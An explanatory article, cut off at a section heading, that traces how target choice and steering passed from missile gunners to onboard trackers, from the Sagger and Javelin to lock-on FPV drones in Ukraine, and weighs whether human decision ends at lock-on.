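# Human target choice and automatic lock-on in guided missiles and drones

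## How missile guidance moved from the gunner's hands into the weapon

A guided weapon is a missile, bomb or drone that can change its course after launch to strike a chosen target. A soldier steered the first anti-tank missiles by hand until they hit. With many weapons now in service, a person views the weapon's image on a screen and marks one object as the target, a step called target designation. Software inside the weapon then follows that object and steers into it, often without further contact with the person.

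Lawyers, engineers and soldiers disagree about how much a person's judgment still governs a strike after software takes over. Understanding that disagreement requires knowing what the person used to do during the missile's flight. Anti-tank missiles show this most clearly because the task stayed much the same for decades, with one gunner firing one missile at one vehicle. *An Ode to the Sagger Drill* (Kim, Webster and colleagues, 2023), a US Army paper on the threat these missiles pose to tanks, sorts them by where the "fire control loop" closes. In this loop, something measures how far the missile is off course, works out a correction and applies it, repeating the process until impact. The loop closes at the launcher under command guidance, with the operator or launcher sending corrections throughout the flight, and inside the missile under homing guidance.

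### The joystick and the wire

The oldest method is manual command guidance. The gunner found a tank, launched the missile, and steered it with a small joystick, which sent signals down a thin wire that unspooled behind the missile. The best-known example is the Soviet Malyutka, which NATO calls the Sagger. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the Sagger gunner had to watch the target and the missile at the same time, a skill that required extensive training and constant practice.

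A hit therefore depended on the gunner's steady hand for the whole flight, and the people under attack soon understood this. Fandom's *9K11 Malyutka*, a volunteer-written wiki page and so a weak source, reports that South Vietnamese tank crews who first met the missile in the Vietnam War were at first fascinated by its slow, erratic flight. Later they fired everything they had at the launch position to make the gunner flinch and lose control. The control cable let the gunner sit no more than fifteen metres from the launcher.

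The Sagger was still dangerous. Egyptian infantry used it against Israeli armour in the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. A bulletin from TRADOC, the US Army's training and doctrine command, later said the war had reaffirmed the tank's offensive value and had also shown dramatically how lethal modern anti-tank weapons were. Manual guidance did not last, and Kim and colleagues call it obsolete against any army of comparable strength.

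With manual steering, a gunner who realised in mid-flight that the target was the wrong vehicle could use the stick to fly the missile into the ground, an ability that later designs took away.

### A sight on the target

Under semi-automatic command guidance, which spread from the 1970s, the gunner only keeps a crosshair on the target, and the launcher steers the missile. A sensor at the launcher tracks an infrared source on the missile and measures how far the missile is from the gunner's line of sight. The launcher then automatically sends commands to bring it back to that line. The American missiles of this kind were TOW, which infantry and vehicles both carried; Dragon, a lighter weapon for a single soldier; and Shillelagh, which armoured vehicles fired from their main gun. FAS records that a later version of the Soviet Sagger used the same system.

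In a related design, laser beam riding, the gunner holds a laser beam on the target and the missile steers itself to stay inside the beam. Kim and colleagues still class it as command guidance because the gunner must keep a clear line of sight to the target until impact.

Command guidance is an old idea, but it is still the usual way to guide an anti-tank missile. Kim and colleagues used a US Defense Intelligence Agency database of filmed firings to list the seven most widely used missile types between 2020 and 2022. Five of them use command guidance, and the other two are the American Javelin and the Israeli Spike. Low cost is a large part of the reason. Kim and colleagues also judge command-guided missiles less vulnerable to electronic jamming than homing ones.

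The gunner no longer steers the missile by hand, but it still follows the gunner's aim. A gunner who has a change of mind can swing the sight away from the vehicle, and the missile will turn aside unless it is already too close.

### The trial at Fort Hunter Liggett

By August 1973, after a few firings of inert missiles at a vehicle that was trying to evade them, the US Army had reason to doubt that holding a crosshair on a tank was easy. The firings were part of a programme of field experiments that Bryson, scientific adviser to the Army command that ran them, traced to a budget decision of December 1970. He listed five missiles in the programme: TOW, Dragon, Shillelagh, the British Swingfire and the French-German Milan. In January 1974 the Army approved a new test of only the three American missiles, to find out how much a manoeuvring target reduced their performance.

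*Overview of ATMT and Analysis of Subphase IIB* (Anderson and Lenz, 1977) describes ATMT's design and part of its results. It treats the distance by which a command-guided missile misses as the combination of two errors: how far the missile strays from the gunner's line of sight, and how far that line strays from the target. The first phase, which ended in December 1974, was a computer study that assumed the gunner's aim was perfect and ranked nine kinds of manoeuvre by how much difficulty they caused the missile.

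The second phase used gunners again. From October to December 1975, at Fort Hunter Liggett in California, they tracked an M60A1 tank, a light scout vehicle and an experimental vehicle called Twister. In one part of the trial the drivers followed marked paths exactly, and in another they performed set manoeuvres in their own way. The vehicles stayed in the gunners' view throughout both parts. Anderson and Lenz analysed a different part, which was closer to combat. Drivers moved freely along a general route, used the terrain as they liked, and were ordered to disappear from view at least once for fifteen seconds or more. Gunners pulled the trigger when they judged the moment right.

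The researchers measured gunners' aiming error without firing missiles. They mounted an infrared beacon on each target vehicle, and the launcher's sensor, which normally measures how far the missile is from the gunner's line of sight, measured how far the vehicle was from that line. Correcting this reading for the beacon's position gave the aiming error.

Controllers beside the weapons logged whether each vehicle was in clear view, partly hidden or out of sight. For every trigger pull, the researchers estimated when a missile would have arrived and compared the vehicle's visibility at the two moments.

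The analysis covered 1,945 simulated firings. In 1,601 of them (82 per cent), the gunner had a clear view of the vehicle both at launch and at the projected impact. In 96 (about 5 per cent), the vehicle was out of sight by the time the missile would have reached it, and Anderson and Lenz counted these as aborts. The vehicles were in clear view for only 62 per cent of the trial time, so the gunners showed some skill in choosing when to fire.

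That skill weakened with distance, because a longer flight left more time for the view to change. Shillelagh gunners in M60A2 tanks had a clear view at both launch and impact in 95 per cent of their shots at the Twister from under 1,600 metres. TOW gunners shooting at the same vehicle from farther away did so in 65 per cent. All these figures are slightly too high, because the method assumes that a view clear at launch and at impact was also clear in between.

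The plan had been to run each gunner's tracking record through a missile simulation to calculate the probability of a hit. This did not work because the vehicle was not continuously in view. At the start and end of each stretch of visibility, the recordings varied widely between gunners, and nobody could tell whether a gunner was still searching for the vehicle or the sensor had not yet picked up the beacon. Anderson and Lenz instead used the paper charts, reading off by hand the largest sideways and vertical errors in each stretch for a sample of 33 sets of trials.

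They collected about 1,100 such peaks in each direction. The sideways peaks averaged 2.3 metres and reached 14.1 metres, and the vertical ones averaged 1.9 metres and reached 8.1. An M60A1 is roughly 3.6 metres wide, so a sideways error of 2.3 metres from its centre would put the crosshair past the edge of a tank seen head-on. These figures cannot be turned into a hit rate, because they describe the worst instant in each stretch rather than the usual aim, and some of the peaks may come from the same recording trouble that ruined the simulations.

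Anderson and Lenz found that no single manoeuvre by the vehicle caused large errors more than any other, and that "maneuver alone cannot be considered as a cause for significant gunner error". An unexpected number of error peaks came while the vehicle was driving in a straight line, often directly toward the gunner. The vehicles' general route ran toward the weapons, which may partly explain this. In the best of sixteen statistical models, the vehicle's speed, acceleration and distance together accounted for 37 per cent of the variation in the size of the error, and distance alone accounted for 36. Vehicles moved faster than average around the moments of greatest error, but the researchers used the highest speed within a short window, which biases that comparison upward.

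The report also sets out the chain of events behind a kill as a product of probabilities:

P(kill) = P(detection) × P(acquisition, given detection) × P(trigger pull, given acquisition) × P(clear view until impact, given trigger pull) × P(hit, given clear view) × P(kill, given hit)

The trial measured only the fourth term, on one piece of ground, but the formula still helps show which steps depend on a person. The first three terms cover the gunner finding and choosing a target, and they apply to every guided weapon that leaves those tasks to a person. Under command guidance, the gunner's hand also affects the fifth term. A gunner who steers the missile until impact can turn it away throughout its flight, but their unsteady aim also affects the result until impact.

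### Homing on a spot of laser light

Homing guidance relies on a seeker, the camera or other sensor in a weapon's nose that supplies the picture or signal used to home in. In semi-active laser homing, the seeker detects laser light reflected from the target, and the missile steers toward the bright spot. Someone must keep the laser on the target until impact. This may be the crew that launched the missile, or another aircraft or a soldier on the ground with a better view. Kim and colleagues give the example of the Hellfire, a missile that American attack helicopters carry. Another version of the Hellfire uses radar and needs no laser.

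With laser guidance, a target stays designated only while the beam is on it. A person who has second thoughts can move the laser spot to empty ground, and the missile will follow if it still has room to turn. Switching the laser off is a worse option, because the missile will still come down somewhere. The launching crew no longer had to watch the target themselves, although somebody still did.

### The case for letting the gunner go

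The Dragon shows why armies wanted more than this. Its original range was about 1,000 metres, so the gunner had to be uncomfortably close to the tank, and the flight could take eleven seconds. During the flight the gunner had to stay in the open and keep the sight on the target, after a launch that could give the position away. Longer-range missiles do not remove the problem. Kim and colleagues estimate that a warned tank crew has 15 to 20 seconds to respond when a missile is fired from three-quarters of its maximum range, and the gunner must stay at the sight for all of that time.

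In an interview, Suhail Muhammad Hamoud, a Syrian opposition gunner who became known as Abu Tow, said he had fired 140 missiles, 128 of them TOWs, and missed with seven. If his count is accurate, practised gunners can do very well with command guidance. He also recalled that once, when he could not change position after firing, a Russian aircraft attacked him and wounded his leg.

By 1992 the US Army was treating gunner survivability as a separate criterion in missile tests. *Infantry Antitank Weapons Tests* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed the Army's choice between an improved Dragon and a Swedish rival as a stopgap missile. The other five performance measures were tank-killing capability, portability, reliability, safety and vulnerability to countermeasures.

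In 1981 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a programme called Tankbreaker to develop a shoulder-fired missile with a range of 2,000 metres that would strike a tank's thin roof. It had to be fire-and-forget, meaning it would need nothing from the operator after launch. When the Army held a competition in 1986 to replace the Dragon, one team offered a missile that followed a laser beam, another a fibre-optic link between missile and gunner, and a third an infrared camera in the missile's nose. The Army chose the camera design, which became the Javelin and reached its first unit in 1996.

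### Lock-on and handoff

Anti-aircraft missiles such as the Stinger had been fire-and-forget for years by then. An aircraft engine is a hot spot against a cold sky, and early heat-seeking missiles needed to detect little more than that. A tank is harder to follow because it sits among rocks, trees, burning wrecks and other tanks, so the weapon needs a picture and a way of finding the same object in the next picture.

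The gunner searches for a target through the day and night sights on the Javelin's reusable launch unit and decides what the object is. The gunner then switches to the picture from the missile's seeker, frames the target with corner marks called track gates, and fires once the missile has locked on.

From then on, software called the tracker follows the designated object. It keeps a reference picture of the framed area and searches each new frame for the region that best matches it in appearance, shape and movement. It compares that region's position with the aim point and sends a correction to the fins. It then replaces the reference with the newest view, because the target looks different as the missile approaches. A tank that is a small blob from two kilometres away fills much of the picture at the end, when the missile may be diving on it from above.

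Lock-on means that the weapon's software is following a particular patch of the image or signal as its target. The term comes from radar. British engineers designed the first radar with this feature for aircraft during the Second World War and called it lock-follow. The Javelin's tracker does not need to recognize a tank. It matches the current patch of the image to the patch from a moment earlier, and it was the gunner who identified that patch as an enemy vehicle.

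The handoff is the moment when steering passes from the operator to the onboard software. A semi-automatic missile such as TOW has no handoff, because its launcher only steers it toward where the gunner points. In the Javelin, the handoff happens at launch.

Weapons also differ in whether the seeker locks on before or after launch. With lock-on before launch, the seeker acquires the target while the operator can still hold fire. With lock-on after launch, it acquires the target in flight, and a person can check what it has acquired only if a data link or fibre-optic line carries the picture back. In some weapons, a person steers for most of the flight and designates a target late, and software then guides the weapon to it. This last automatic stage is terminal guidance.

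| Guidance | Example | What the person does before launch | What the person does in flight | When a change of mind can last take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual command | Sagger (early versions) | Finds and identifies the target | Watches missile and target together and flies the missile by joystick | Until the missile is too close to turn aside |
| Semi-automatic command | TOW, Dragon, Shillelagh | Finds and identifies the target, puts the sight on it | Keeps the sight on the target while the launcher corrects the missile | Until the missile is too close to turn aside |
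| Semi-active laser homing | Hellfire (laser version) | Finds and identifies the target, arranges who will mark it | Keeps the laser spot on the target | Until the missile is too close to follow a moved spot |
| Imaging seeker, lock-on before launch | Javelin | Finds and identifies the target, frames it, confirms lock-on | Nothing; the gunner can take cover | The trigger pull |

### The price of fire-and-forget

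The main thing armies gave up is shown in the last column of the table. A Javelin gunner who sees a white flag, a child beside the vehicle or a friendly marking two seconds after firing cannot stop or redirect the missile. The gunner's unsteady aim no longer affects the flight, but the tracker may follow the wrong patch of the image.

GAO's *Javelin Antitank Weapon* (1992) found that the Army's estimate of the programme's total cost had risen from $7.6 billion in June 1989 to $11.9 billion in August 1991. Development had stretched from 36 months to 54. The worst problem was the seeker's detector array. At one stage, at most 2 percent of the original contractor's arrays met the full standard, and the programme had to change suppliers.

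Three decades later the Javelin is an established weapon. DOT&E's *Javelin Antitank Missile System*, an assessment by the Pentagon's operational test office for the 2025 fiscal year, gives its range as 2,500 metres and lists its targets as tanks, light vehicles and people in the open. Kim and colleagues nevertheless found that missiles that home on their own and dive on the target were relatively rare in 2023, and expected them to replace command guidance slowly, over about two decades.

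Fire-and-forget also left identification entirely to the gunner. The launch unit's sight has a higher resolution than the missile's seeker, whose original detector was a grid of 64 by 64 points, because only the gunner has to tell a friendly tank from an enemy one. GAO noted that the Army had never required the Javelin to make that distinction, but that the Defense Department thought modern weapons needed to be able to and that the 1991 Gulf War had strengthened the case for it. The U.S. Army's *Javelin* (2013), a training circular, covers detecting, classifying, recognising and identifying a target under separate headings, all before the heading on engagement. A Javelin gunner has to finish all four steps before pulling the trigger, because the missile cannot receive new information after launch.

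## How drones in Ukraine came to finish attacks on their own

A Javelin gunner hands steering to software to take cover. Drone pilots in Ukraine, who already sit kilometres from the target, do so because they often lose the drone's video in the last seconds before impact.

An FPV (first-person view) drone is a small drone that a pilot flies by watching live video from its camera. Many carry an explosive charge and destroy themselves on impact. Without extra software, such a drone is a command-guided weapon like the Sagger. The drone sends video to the pilot by radio, and the pilot sends back steering commands by radio to correct its course until impact. A pilot who sees at the last moment that the target is the wrong one can pull away if both signals still get through.

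### Losing the picture before impact

The radio signals between a small drone and its pilot travel in nearly straight lines. A drone above the treetops has a clear path to its pilot, but when it descends to hit a vehicle, hills, woods and buildings block the signal. Pilots call this limit the radio horizon. According to The War Zone's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way*, the video often breaks up or cuts out just before impact, and the problem gets worse with distance from the pilot.

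Jamming has the same effect. A jammer transmits noise on the drone's frequencies. By early 2024 crews were increasingly mounting jammers on the vehicles that drones attacked, so the interference was worst at the end of the attack. Euromaidan Press' *They evolve* reports that a Ukrainian drone commander with the call sign Magyar, who examined a captured Russian drone that spring, named the radio horizon and jamming as the main causes of failure.

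A cable avoids both problems, because jammers cannot disrupt a signal in an optical fibre and hills do not block it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine begins using FPV drones with post-target-lock autonomous homing* (2024) describes a Russian FPV drone that carried a ten-kilometre coil of thin fibre. Like the wire on the Sagger and TOW missiles, the fibre carries guidance commands, and it also gives the pilot a clear picture and full control until impact. But the drone is useless if the cable is cut, and a drone without a cable can carry a heavier charge.

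Engineers could also enable the drone to finish an attack without the link. The camera the pilot uses to fly an FPV drone can also serve as the seeker, so the drone does not need a specially developed detector like the Javelin's, and a small computer can run the tracker. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that Ukrainian developers kept costs down by building on open-source vision software and training small models that run on cheap chips.

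### The first drones with lock-on

Small weapons with automatic terminal guidance existed before the FPV versions. One is the American Switchblade, which Ukraine has used against Russia. It is a loitering munition, a drone that can wait in the air until its operator finds a target, and its autopilot takes over for the final run.

Russia's equivalent is the Lancet. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) dates the first Russian use of drones with machine vision, meaning an onboard tracker, to the Lancet-3 in mid to late 2023. The Lancet's lock-on did not work reliably. Footage published in late January 2024 showed a Lancet-3 lock onto an armoured vehicle, turn aside at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The following month, Western experts questioned how automated the weapon was.

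The first report of lock-on in a Russian FPV drone came on 6 January 2024 from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in electronic warfare known as Flash. He said he had intercepted the video signal of a Russian drone with machine vision and automatic target acquisition, but did not say where on the front. He judged it more accurate than ordinary FPV drones, less dependent on its pilot and immune to jamming. *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, January 7, 2024* (Wolkov, Harward and colleagues, 2024), published by the Institute for the Study of War, repeated his report without naming him. By April, Euromaidan Press was attributing the same judgements to the institute, which made one man's report look like independent confirmation. His term "automatic target acquisition" could mean either that the drone followed a target the pilot had marked or that it found the target itself.

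In February 2024 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital transformation minister, announced two Ukrainian alternatives to the Lancet. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drones Autonomously Target and Destroy Russian SAM Fleet* reports that Fedorov said they had lock-on, and that both had passed preliminary tests and would soon go to the front. It also shows stills from a video by Ukraine's security service, the SBU, of a homing drone striking Russian Buk and Tor air-defence vehicles in spring 2024.

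The Ukrainian FPV demonstrations began in March, when Serhii Sternenko, a volunteer who raises money for drones, published a video from the 60th and 63rd Mechanized Brigades. By his account, the drone locked onto a Russian tank, lost its link to jamming, and still flew on and hit the tank. He posted a second video in which the 46th Airmobile Brigade attacked a parked car.

The War Zone thought the claims somewhat overblown, for good reasons. Another drone filmed the tank strike from too far away to show details of the attacking drone. Both targets appeared to be standing still, so an autopilot that merely held its last heading after the link failed could have hit them without a tracker. Sternenko also had reason to present the technology well, because he was asking the public for 50 million hryvnias (about $1.2 million) to develop it and buy more than 1,300 such drones. He did say that it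 still needed work.

The Russian drone that Magyar took apart was better evidence that such drones existed. Ukrainian forces recovered it in Kherson region after jamming brought it down, and he reported finding an onboard computer that handled targeting. Jamming could still bring down a drone with this equipment because the software can help only once the pilot has found a target and locked on. Magyar also said that a beginner could now do the work of an experienced pilot, because the pilot only had to bring the drone to where it could lock on to the target.

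In April, Wild Hornets, a group of Ukrainian volunteer engineers, released test footage of a drone whose software outlined people and vehicles for the pilot to choose from. Sternenko said the Russians had been testing their own systems since about February. Within about four months of Beskrestnov's intercept, both armies had FPV drones that could lock on, though mostly as prototypes.

### An attack from the operator's side

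NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) gives the clearest account by an outside witness. It describes a test in a field near Kyiv of a drone belonging to The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes a widely used guidance module. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* relays an analysis of combat video by Defense Express, a Ukrainian defence news site. Russian forces had reportedly intercepted the video feed from a Ukrainian drone. The two accounts describe different flights, and perhaps different software, but much the same sequence of events.

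The pilot first flies the drone by hand toward the area and uses its camera to search for a target. In the intercepted feed, the radio link failed several times during this stage and came back each time. If it had failed for good, the mission would have ended, because the software did not yet have a target to follow.

Fifty-six seconds into the combat video, a menu appeared with prompts for guidance and a notice that the drone was waiting for the operator to confirm a target. The pilot then marked an object. In the test near Kyiv, a pilot with the call sign Professor selected a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, and checked his monitor.

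Professor saw a red flash, which meant that the drone had locked on, and let go of the control stick. In the combat video, the on-screen message changed from "Aim" to "Attacking" at 1 minute 2 seconds, six seconds after the prompt appeared. The pilot may have thought about the target for longer than that, since he may have been looking at it well before the prompt.

Once the tracker is steering, the pilot may still receive video for some time. When the drone drops below the radio horizon or comes close to a jammer, the pilot loses the video link, but the tracker keeps steering the drone toward its target.

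**Impact.** The drone strikes the object its tracker is following. According to Defense Express, the system in the intercepted video could not aim at a particular weak point, which matters against armour. The officers and manufacturers CSIS interviewed also expected a hit within a reasonable radius rather than on a chosen spot. Professor's drone carried no explosive.

A Javelin gunner's last chance to stop the attack is always the trigger pull. CSIS reports that Ukrainian practice lets drone operators override the automatic functions. They can do that only while the link holds. After handoff, the pilot's last chance to stop the attack therefore depends on the terrain and on enemy jammers, and the pilot cannot know in advance when it will come. The pilot may be able to watch and intervene almost until the end, or may lose the picture a second after lock-on.

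### How far out the handoff happens

The farther the drone is from the target at handoff, the longer it flies without guaranteed human control, and the smaller the target looked when the pilot chose it. Most published figures for this distance come from companies that sell the systems.

| System | Stated distance | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Early Ukrainian system, probably 2024 | Last 100 metres | Espreso, relaying Defense Express |
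| Lupynis-10-TFL-1, The Fourth Law's own drone | Last 500 metres | NPR, after visiting the company |
| Kolibri 10 Advance with the TFL-1 module | Designation from up to 1,000 metres | The Fourth Law's specification, in DroneXL |
| ZIR module | Lock-on from 1 kilometre | ZIR System, the maker, in CSIS's study |

The 100-metre figure appears in Espreso's *AI, target tracker, microcomputer*, a Ukrainian news item about a system built on a home-made microcomputer. The two TFL-1 figures can both be right, since 1,000 metres is the farthest distance at which the operator can designate a target and 500 metres is how far the computer flies the drone in NPR's description. ZIR System also says its module can work on its own for up to three kilometres and hit vehicles moving at 64 kilometres an hour. DroneXL, a trade news site, gives 80 kilometres an hour for the TFL-1.

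A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds and a kilometre in 36.

According to CSIS, onboard software can recognise a target from about one kilometre away on average in combat, up from 300 metres, and from two kilometres in ideal conditions. Its study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, so these figures come largely from the industry. But a Ukrainian manufacturer cited by the Institute for the Study of War, who had tested machine vision for almost two years, said in May 2025 that the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres.

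Part of the gap may come from the difference between recognising a target and following one, since a tracker like the Javelin's can follow a target without recognising it. Cameras also differ a great deal, and a pilot who hands over at a kilometre with a cheap one has marked only a few dark pixels on a road. Companies may also report their best result without the average one, so I would treat the larger numbers as upper limits under good conditions.

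### From test videos to catalogue orders

Progress slowed after the spring of 2024. That summer, the head of a Ukrainian drone company blamed weak guidance algorithms for the delays. He also said the Russians had placed many of their jammers along the front line rather than beside likely targets. Lock-on could not solve this problem, because a drone could lose its link soon after launch, long before its pilot had a target to select. Both armies put much of their effort into fibre-optic drones instead, which were simpler to build in large numbers.

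Russia's main lock-on project of this period was the Tyuvik, a light attack drone. Its developers presented it in June 2024 and announced serial production in mid-May 2025. According to the Institute for the Study of War, they say that once an operator has chosen the target, the drone can strike on its own, without satellite navigation or contact with the pilot.

The best-documented Ukrainian product is the TFL-1, a module that drone makers build into their own aircraft. It is made by The Fourth Law, a company Yaroslav Azhnyuk founded in Kyiv in 2023. A Ukrainian colonel, Ruslan Shevchuk, told the website TechUkraine that pilots had flown drones with the TFL-1 since March 2025. By September, the module had a NATO catalogue code, which makes it easier for the armed forces to buy, and the manufacturer Vyriy was selling a drone with the module inside for 18,500 hryvnias, then about $448. Azhnyuk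 said the module added roughly 10 percent to the cost. The company claims that the module multiplies the success rate by two to four, but has published no test data to support this.

By October 2025 the Russians had added lock-on to larger aircraft. Kohanets's *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss* relays a Defense Express report, again based on Beskrestnov and intercepted footage, which showed lock-on working on the Molniya, a fixed-wing strike drone. Beskrestnov said such systems were "no longer news" on FPV drones, but that guiding a fixed-wing drone in wind was hard. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that a Molniya chose its own target in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026.

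Two Ukrainian drones received catalogue codes in July 2026. Channel 24's *Работает ночью и в условиях РЭБ* (2026) reported on 17 July that The Fourth Law had received a code for a version of its own Lupynis drone with a thermal camera for night attacks. Three days later, Channel 24's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* (2026) reported that the Kolibri 10 Advance had also received one. The Kolibri combines the TFL-1 with an airframe from TAF Industries, one of Ukraine's largest FPV manufacturers. Units can order it through state purchasing channels and can pay with points they earn for confirmed strikes.

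DroneXL reports differing figures for the Kolibri's range. One Ukrainian outlet, Militarnyi, gives it as more than 40 kilometres, while the companies told another, The Defender, that it is 15 to 30 kilometres depending on the weight of the warhead. Both may be correct, but the figures call for caution because neither company has published range tests with a full load. According to DroneXL, a person finds the target and commits to the strike, and the software flies the last stretch.

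The Kolibri now has a second guidance option, a module called AURA AI from the Estonian-Ukrainian company DOD Solution, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module*, which repeats an announcement by TAF. The module draws rectangles around possible targets, and the drone homes in after the operator confirms the attack. TAF says the 93rd Mechanized Brigade and the 3rd Assault Brigade have tested it successfully in combat.

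On 1 December 2026 The Fourth Law merged with its sister company Odd Systems, which makes thermal cameras. Tech.eu's *Fourth Law and Odd Systems merge as Ukraine's defencetech sector scales internationally* (2026) reports that modules with fuller autonomy are still in testing. With the TFL-1, the operator selects the target.

### How many drones have it

Company announcements can make lock-on sound universal, and the word "autonomous" is also confusing. Ukraine has no legal definition of the term, according to CSIS, and Ukrainian sources often use it for any unmanned vehicle or for one with a few automatic functions. An "autonomous drone" in a press release may only follow a target that a pilot has chosen.

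Both independent studies found limited use. CSIS reports that in 2024 Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 drones with some form of AI, equal to about half of one percent of the nearly two million drones Ukraine built that year. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither side had used drones with AI or machine learning at scale. The manufacturer who doubted the cameras also called the technology "raw" on tactical drones and said that it had trouble with moving targets. He thought terminal guidance worked normally on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but that quadcopters had difficulty getting close enough to a target to use it. A Ukrainian company commander also described limited use at the front, where the priority was fibre-optic drones.

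These judgments are now a year and a half old, and the industry has grown since. In *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield* (Kakissis, 2026), Azhnyuk says that Ukraine will build more than seven million FPV drones in 2026, or about 580,000 a month. DroneXL, citing The Defender, reports that Ukrainian factories make tens of thousands of drones with The Fourth Law's modules every month. That would be about 3 percent of monthly FPV output if the number is 20,000, and about 15 percent if it is 90,000. These shares are rough, because some of the modules go into other kinds of drone and both figures come from the industry or from press reports about it.

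Other manufacturers, including ZIR System and DOD Solution, add to that share, but nobody has published by how much. DroneXL wrote that automatic guidance over the last stretch of flight was already standard across Ukraine's FPV fleet in October 2025. For that to be true, those other companies would have to supply several times as many modules as The Fourth Law, which describes itself as a leader in the field.

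Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine’s Fourth Law and Odd Systems combine to scale drone cameras* reports the merger announcement's larger figures, which put the two companies' products on hundreds of thousands of drones from more than 200 manufacturers. That total includes drones that carry one of their cameras but no guidance software. The count for guidance alone, more than 70 military units, comes from the company itself and doesn't show how many of a unit's drones have the module or how often pilots use it. Both companies say demand exceeds what they can make.

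In early 2024, lock-on existed in a handful of prototypes. Ukrainian units now order it from a catalogue, but based on the available figures, most FPV drones probably still need a pilot until impact. The share of Russian drones with lock-on is harder to estimate, because Beskrestnov's intercepts and the wreckage that Ukrainian soldiers recover show which types have it but not how many drones do. In May 2025, Ukrainian officers reported seeing more Russian drones with AI functions, but did not specify which drones or how many.

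## The view that the human decision is complete at lock-on

On one view, the pilot in the test near Kyiv had finished deciding by the time he let go of the control stick. He had found a car, chosen it and marked it, and the software only carried out his choice. People who hold this view think human judgment lies in choosing what to strike. They consider flying the drone to the target a skill, which software can take over without any loss of judgment.

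### Who holds the view

Soldiers tend to take the view for granted. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator, analyses combat lessons for Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment. In August 2026 he told Business Insider, in remarks that the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN relayed, that it was great to have a drone do the rest of the work after the operator locks on. One of his examples was the Hornet, a mid-range strike drone that communicates with its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal. A steep dive can break this link, so the operator may lose contact just as the attack begins. Zhluktenko still said that every system now on the battlefield largely keeps a person in control. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, which covers the same interview, describes a soldier who identifies the target by sight, selects it and marks it before the software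 does anything.

Manufacturers describe their products in similar terms. Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter on the country's defence industry, writes that The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module lets a drone automatically strike "a target selected by the operator". Bohdan Sas, president of the Ukrainian drone company Buntar Aerospace, told Business Insider that final lock-on and guidance were a small step and relatively easy to automate. Companies have a commercial reason to describe their products this way, because Ukraine's position, according to *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, is that a human must make any decision to strike, and a module that only carries out a pilot's choice fits that position.

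Ukrainian practice does not fully match this view. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote CSIS's study of Ukrainian drones, said in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that people there commonly think a human must be able to step in and stop a strike. She was discussing drones that could find their own targets, which made too many mistakes to be trusted alone. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that defence ministry rules now prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stages of interception.

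The most official version of this view is US policy, which treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if a person has selected the target it engages. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, likens such weapons to today's precision-guided ones. Work (2021), a former US deputy secretary of defense, gives the fullest defence of the view in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*. In his account, a person chooses a semi-autonomous weapon's target before activating it, whereas an autonomous weapon selects a target after a person activates it. He argues that once a person has started a sequence meant to end in lethal force, weapons "may complete the sequence on their own without further human oversight". He traces the practice to May 1943, when Fido, an air-dropped torpedo that homed on the sound of German submarines, first went into combat.

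Work's category covers more weapons than the view about lock-on does. It includes a bomb that releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles, because a person selected the group, although each munition finds its own vehicle. Gubrud (2015), a critic of the policy, pointed out that the Pentagon also applied the label to an anti-ship missile that searches for a fleet and picks out one ship. The label therefore does not prove that a person saw and chose the object the weapon hit. Javelin gunners and FPV pilots usually do see and choose the object, so their weapons are the best case for the view.

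### Choosing one object

According to the Kyiv Independent, the tracking software is fairly simple, and an FPV pilot can mark anything on the screen, such as a soldier, a bunker or an air-defence launcher. This simplicity supports the view that the human decision is complete at lock-on. A tracker that cannot tell a tank from a haystack cannot choose between them, so the choice to strike the tank was entirely the pilot's.

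If the pilot marks a haystack by mistake, even a perfect tracker will follow it as reliably as a real target. Work cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and people made most of those errors. Someone who holds the view can fairly conclude that choosing the target matters more than guiding the weapon to it. But a pilot who flies by hand sees the target more closely every second and may notice a mistake. After handoff, that closer view helps only while the link holds.

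A person's choice of target can be more complicated than one pilot looking at one screen. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes a strike by a unit commanded by Heorhii Volkov in Ukraine's 13th Khartiia Brigade. A reconnaissance drone found an enemy vehicle, Volkov ordered the attack, and a second drone with AI targeting took off about 20 kilometres from the target. The radio link was unreliable, but the lock held and the drone hit the vehicle. Volkov ordered the attack based on the first drone's pictures, but the lock used the second drone's, so somebody had to match the vehicle in the two views.

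Work requires anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon to know enough about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's likely performance to judge whether the attack is lawful. A pilot who marks a barely visible vehicle from a kilometre away has chosen an object, but whether the pilot meets Work's condition depends on what is already known about the vehicle from other sources, such as a reconnaissance drone.

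### The bullet and the attack dog

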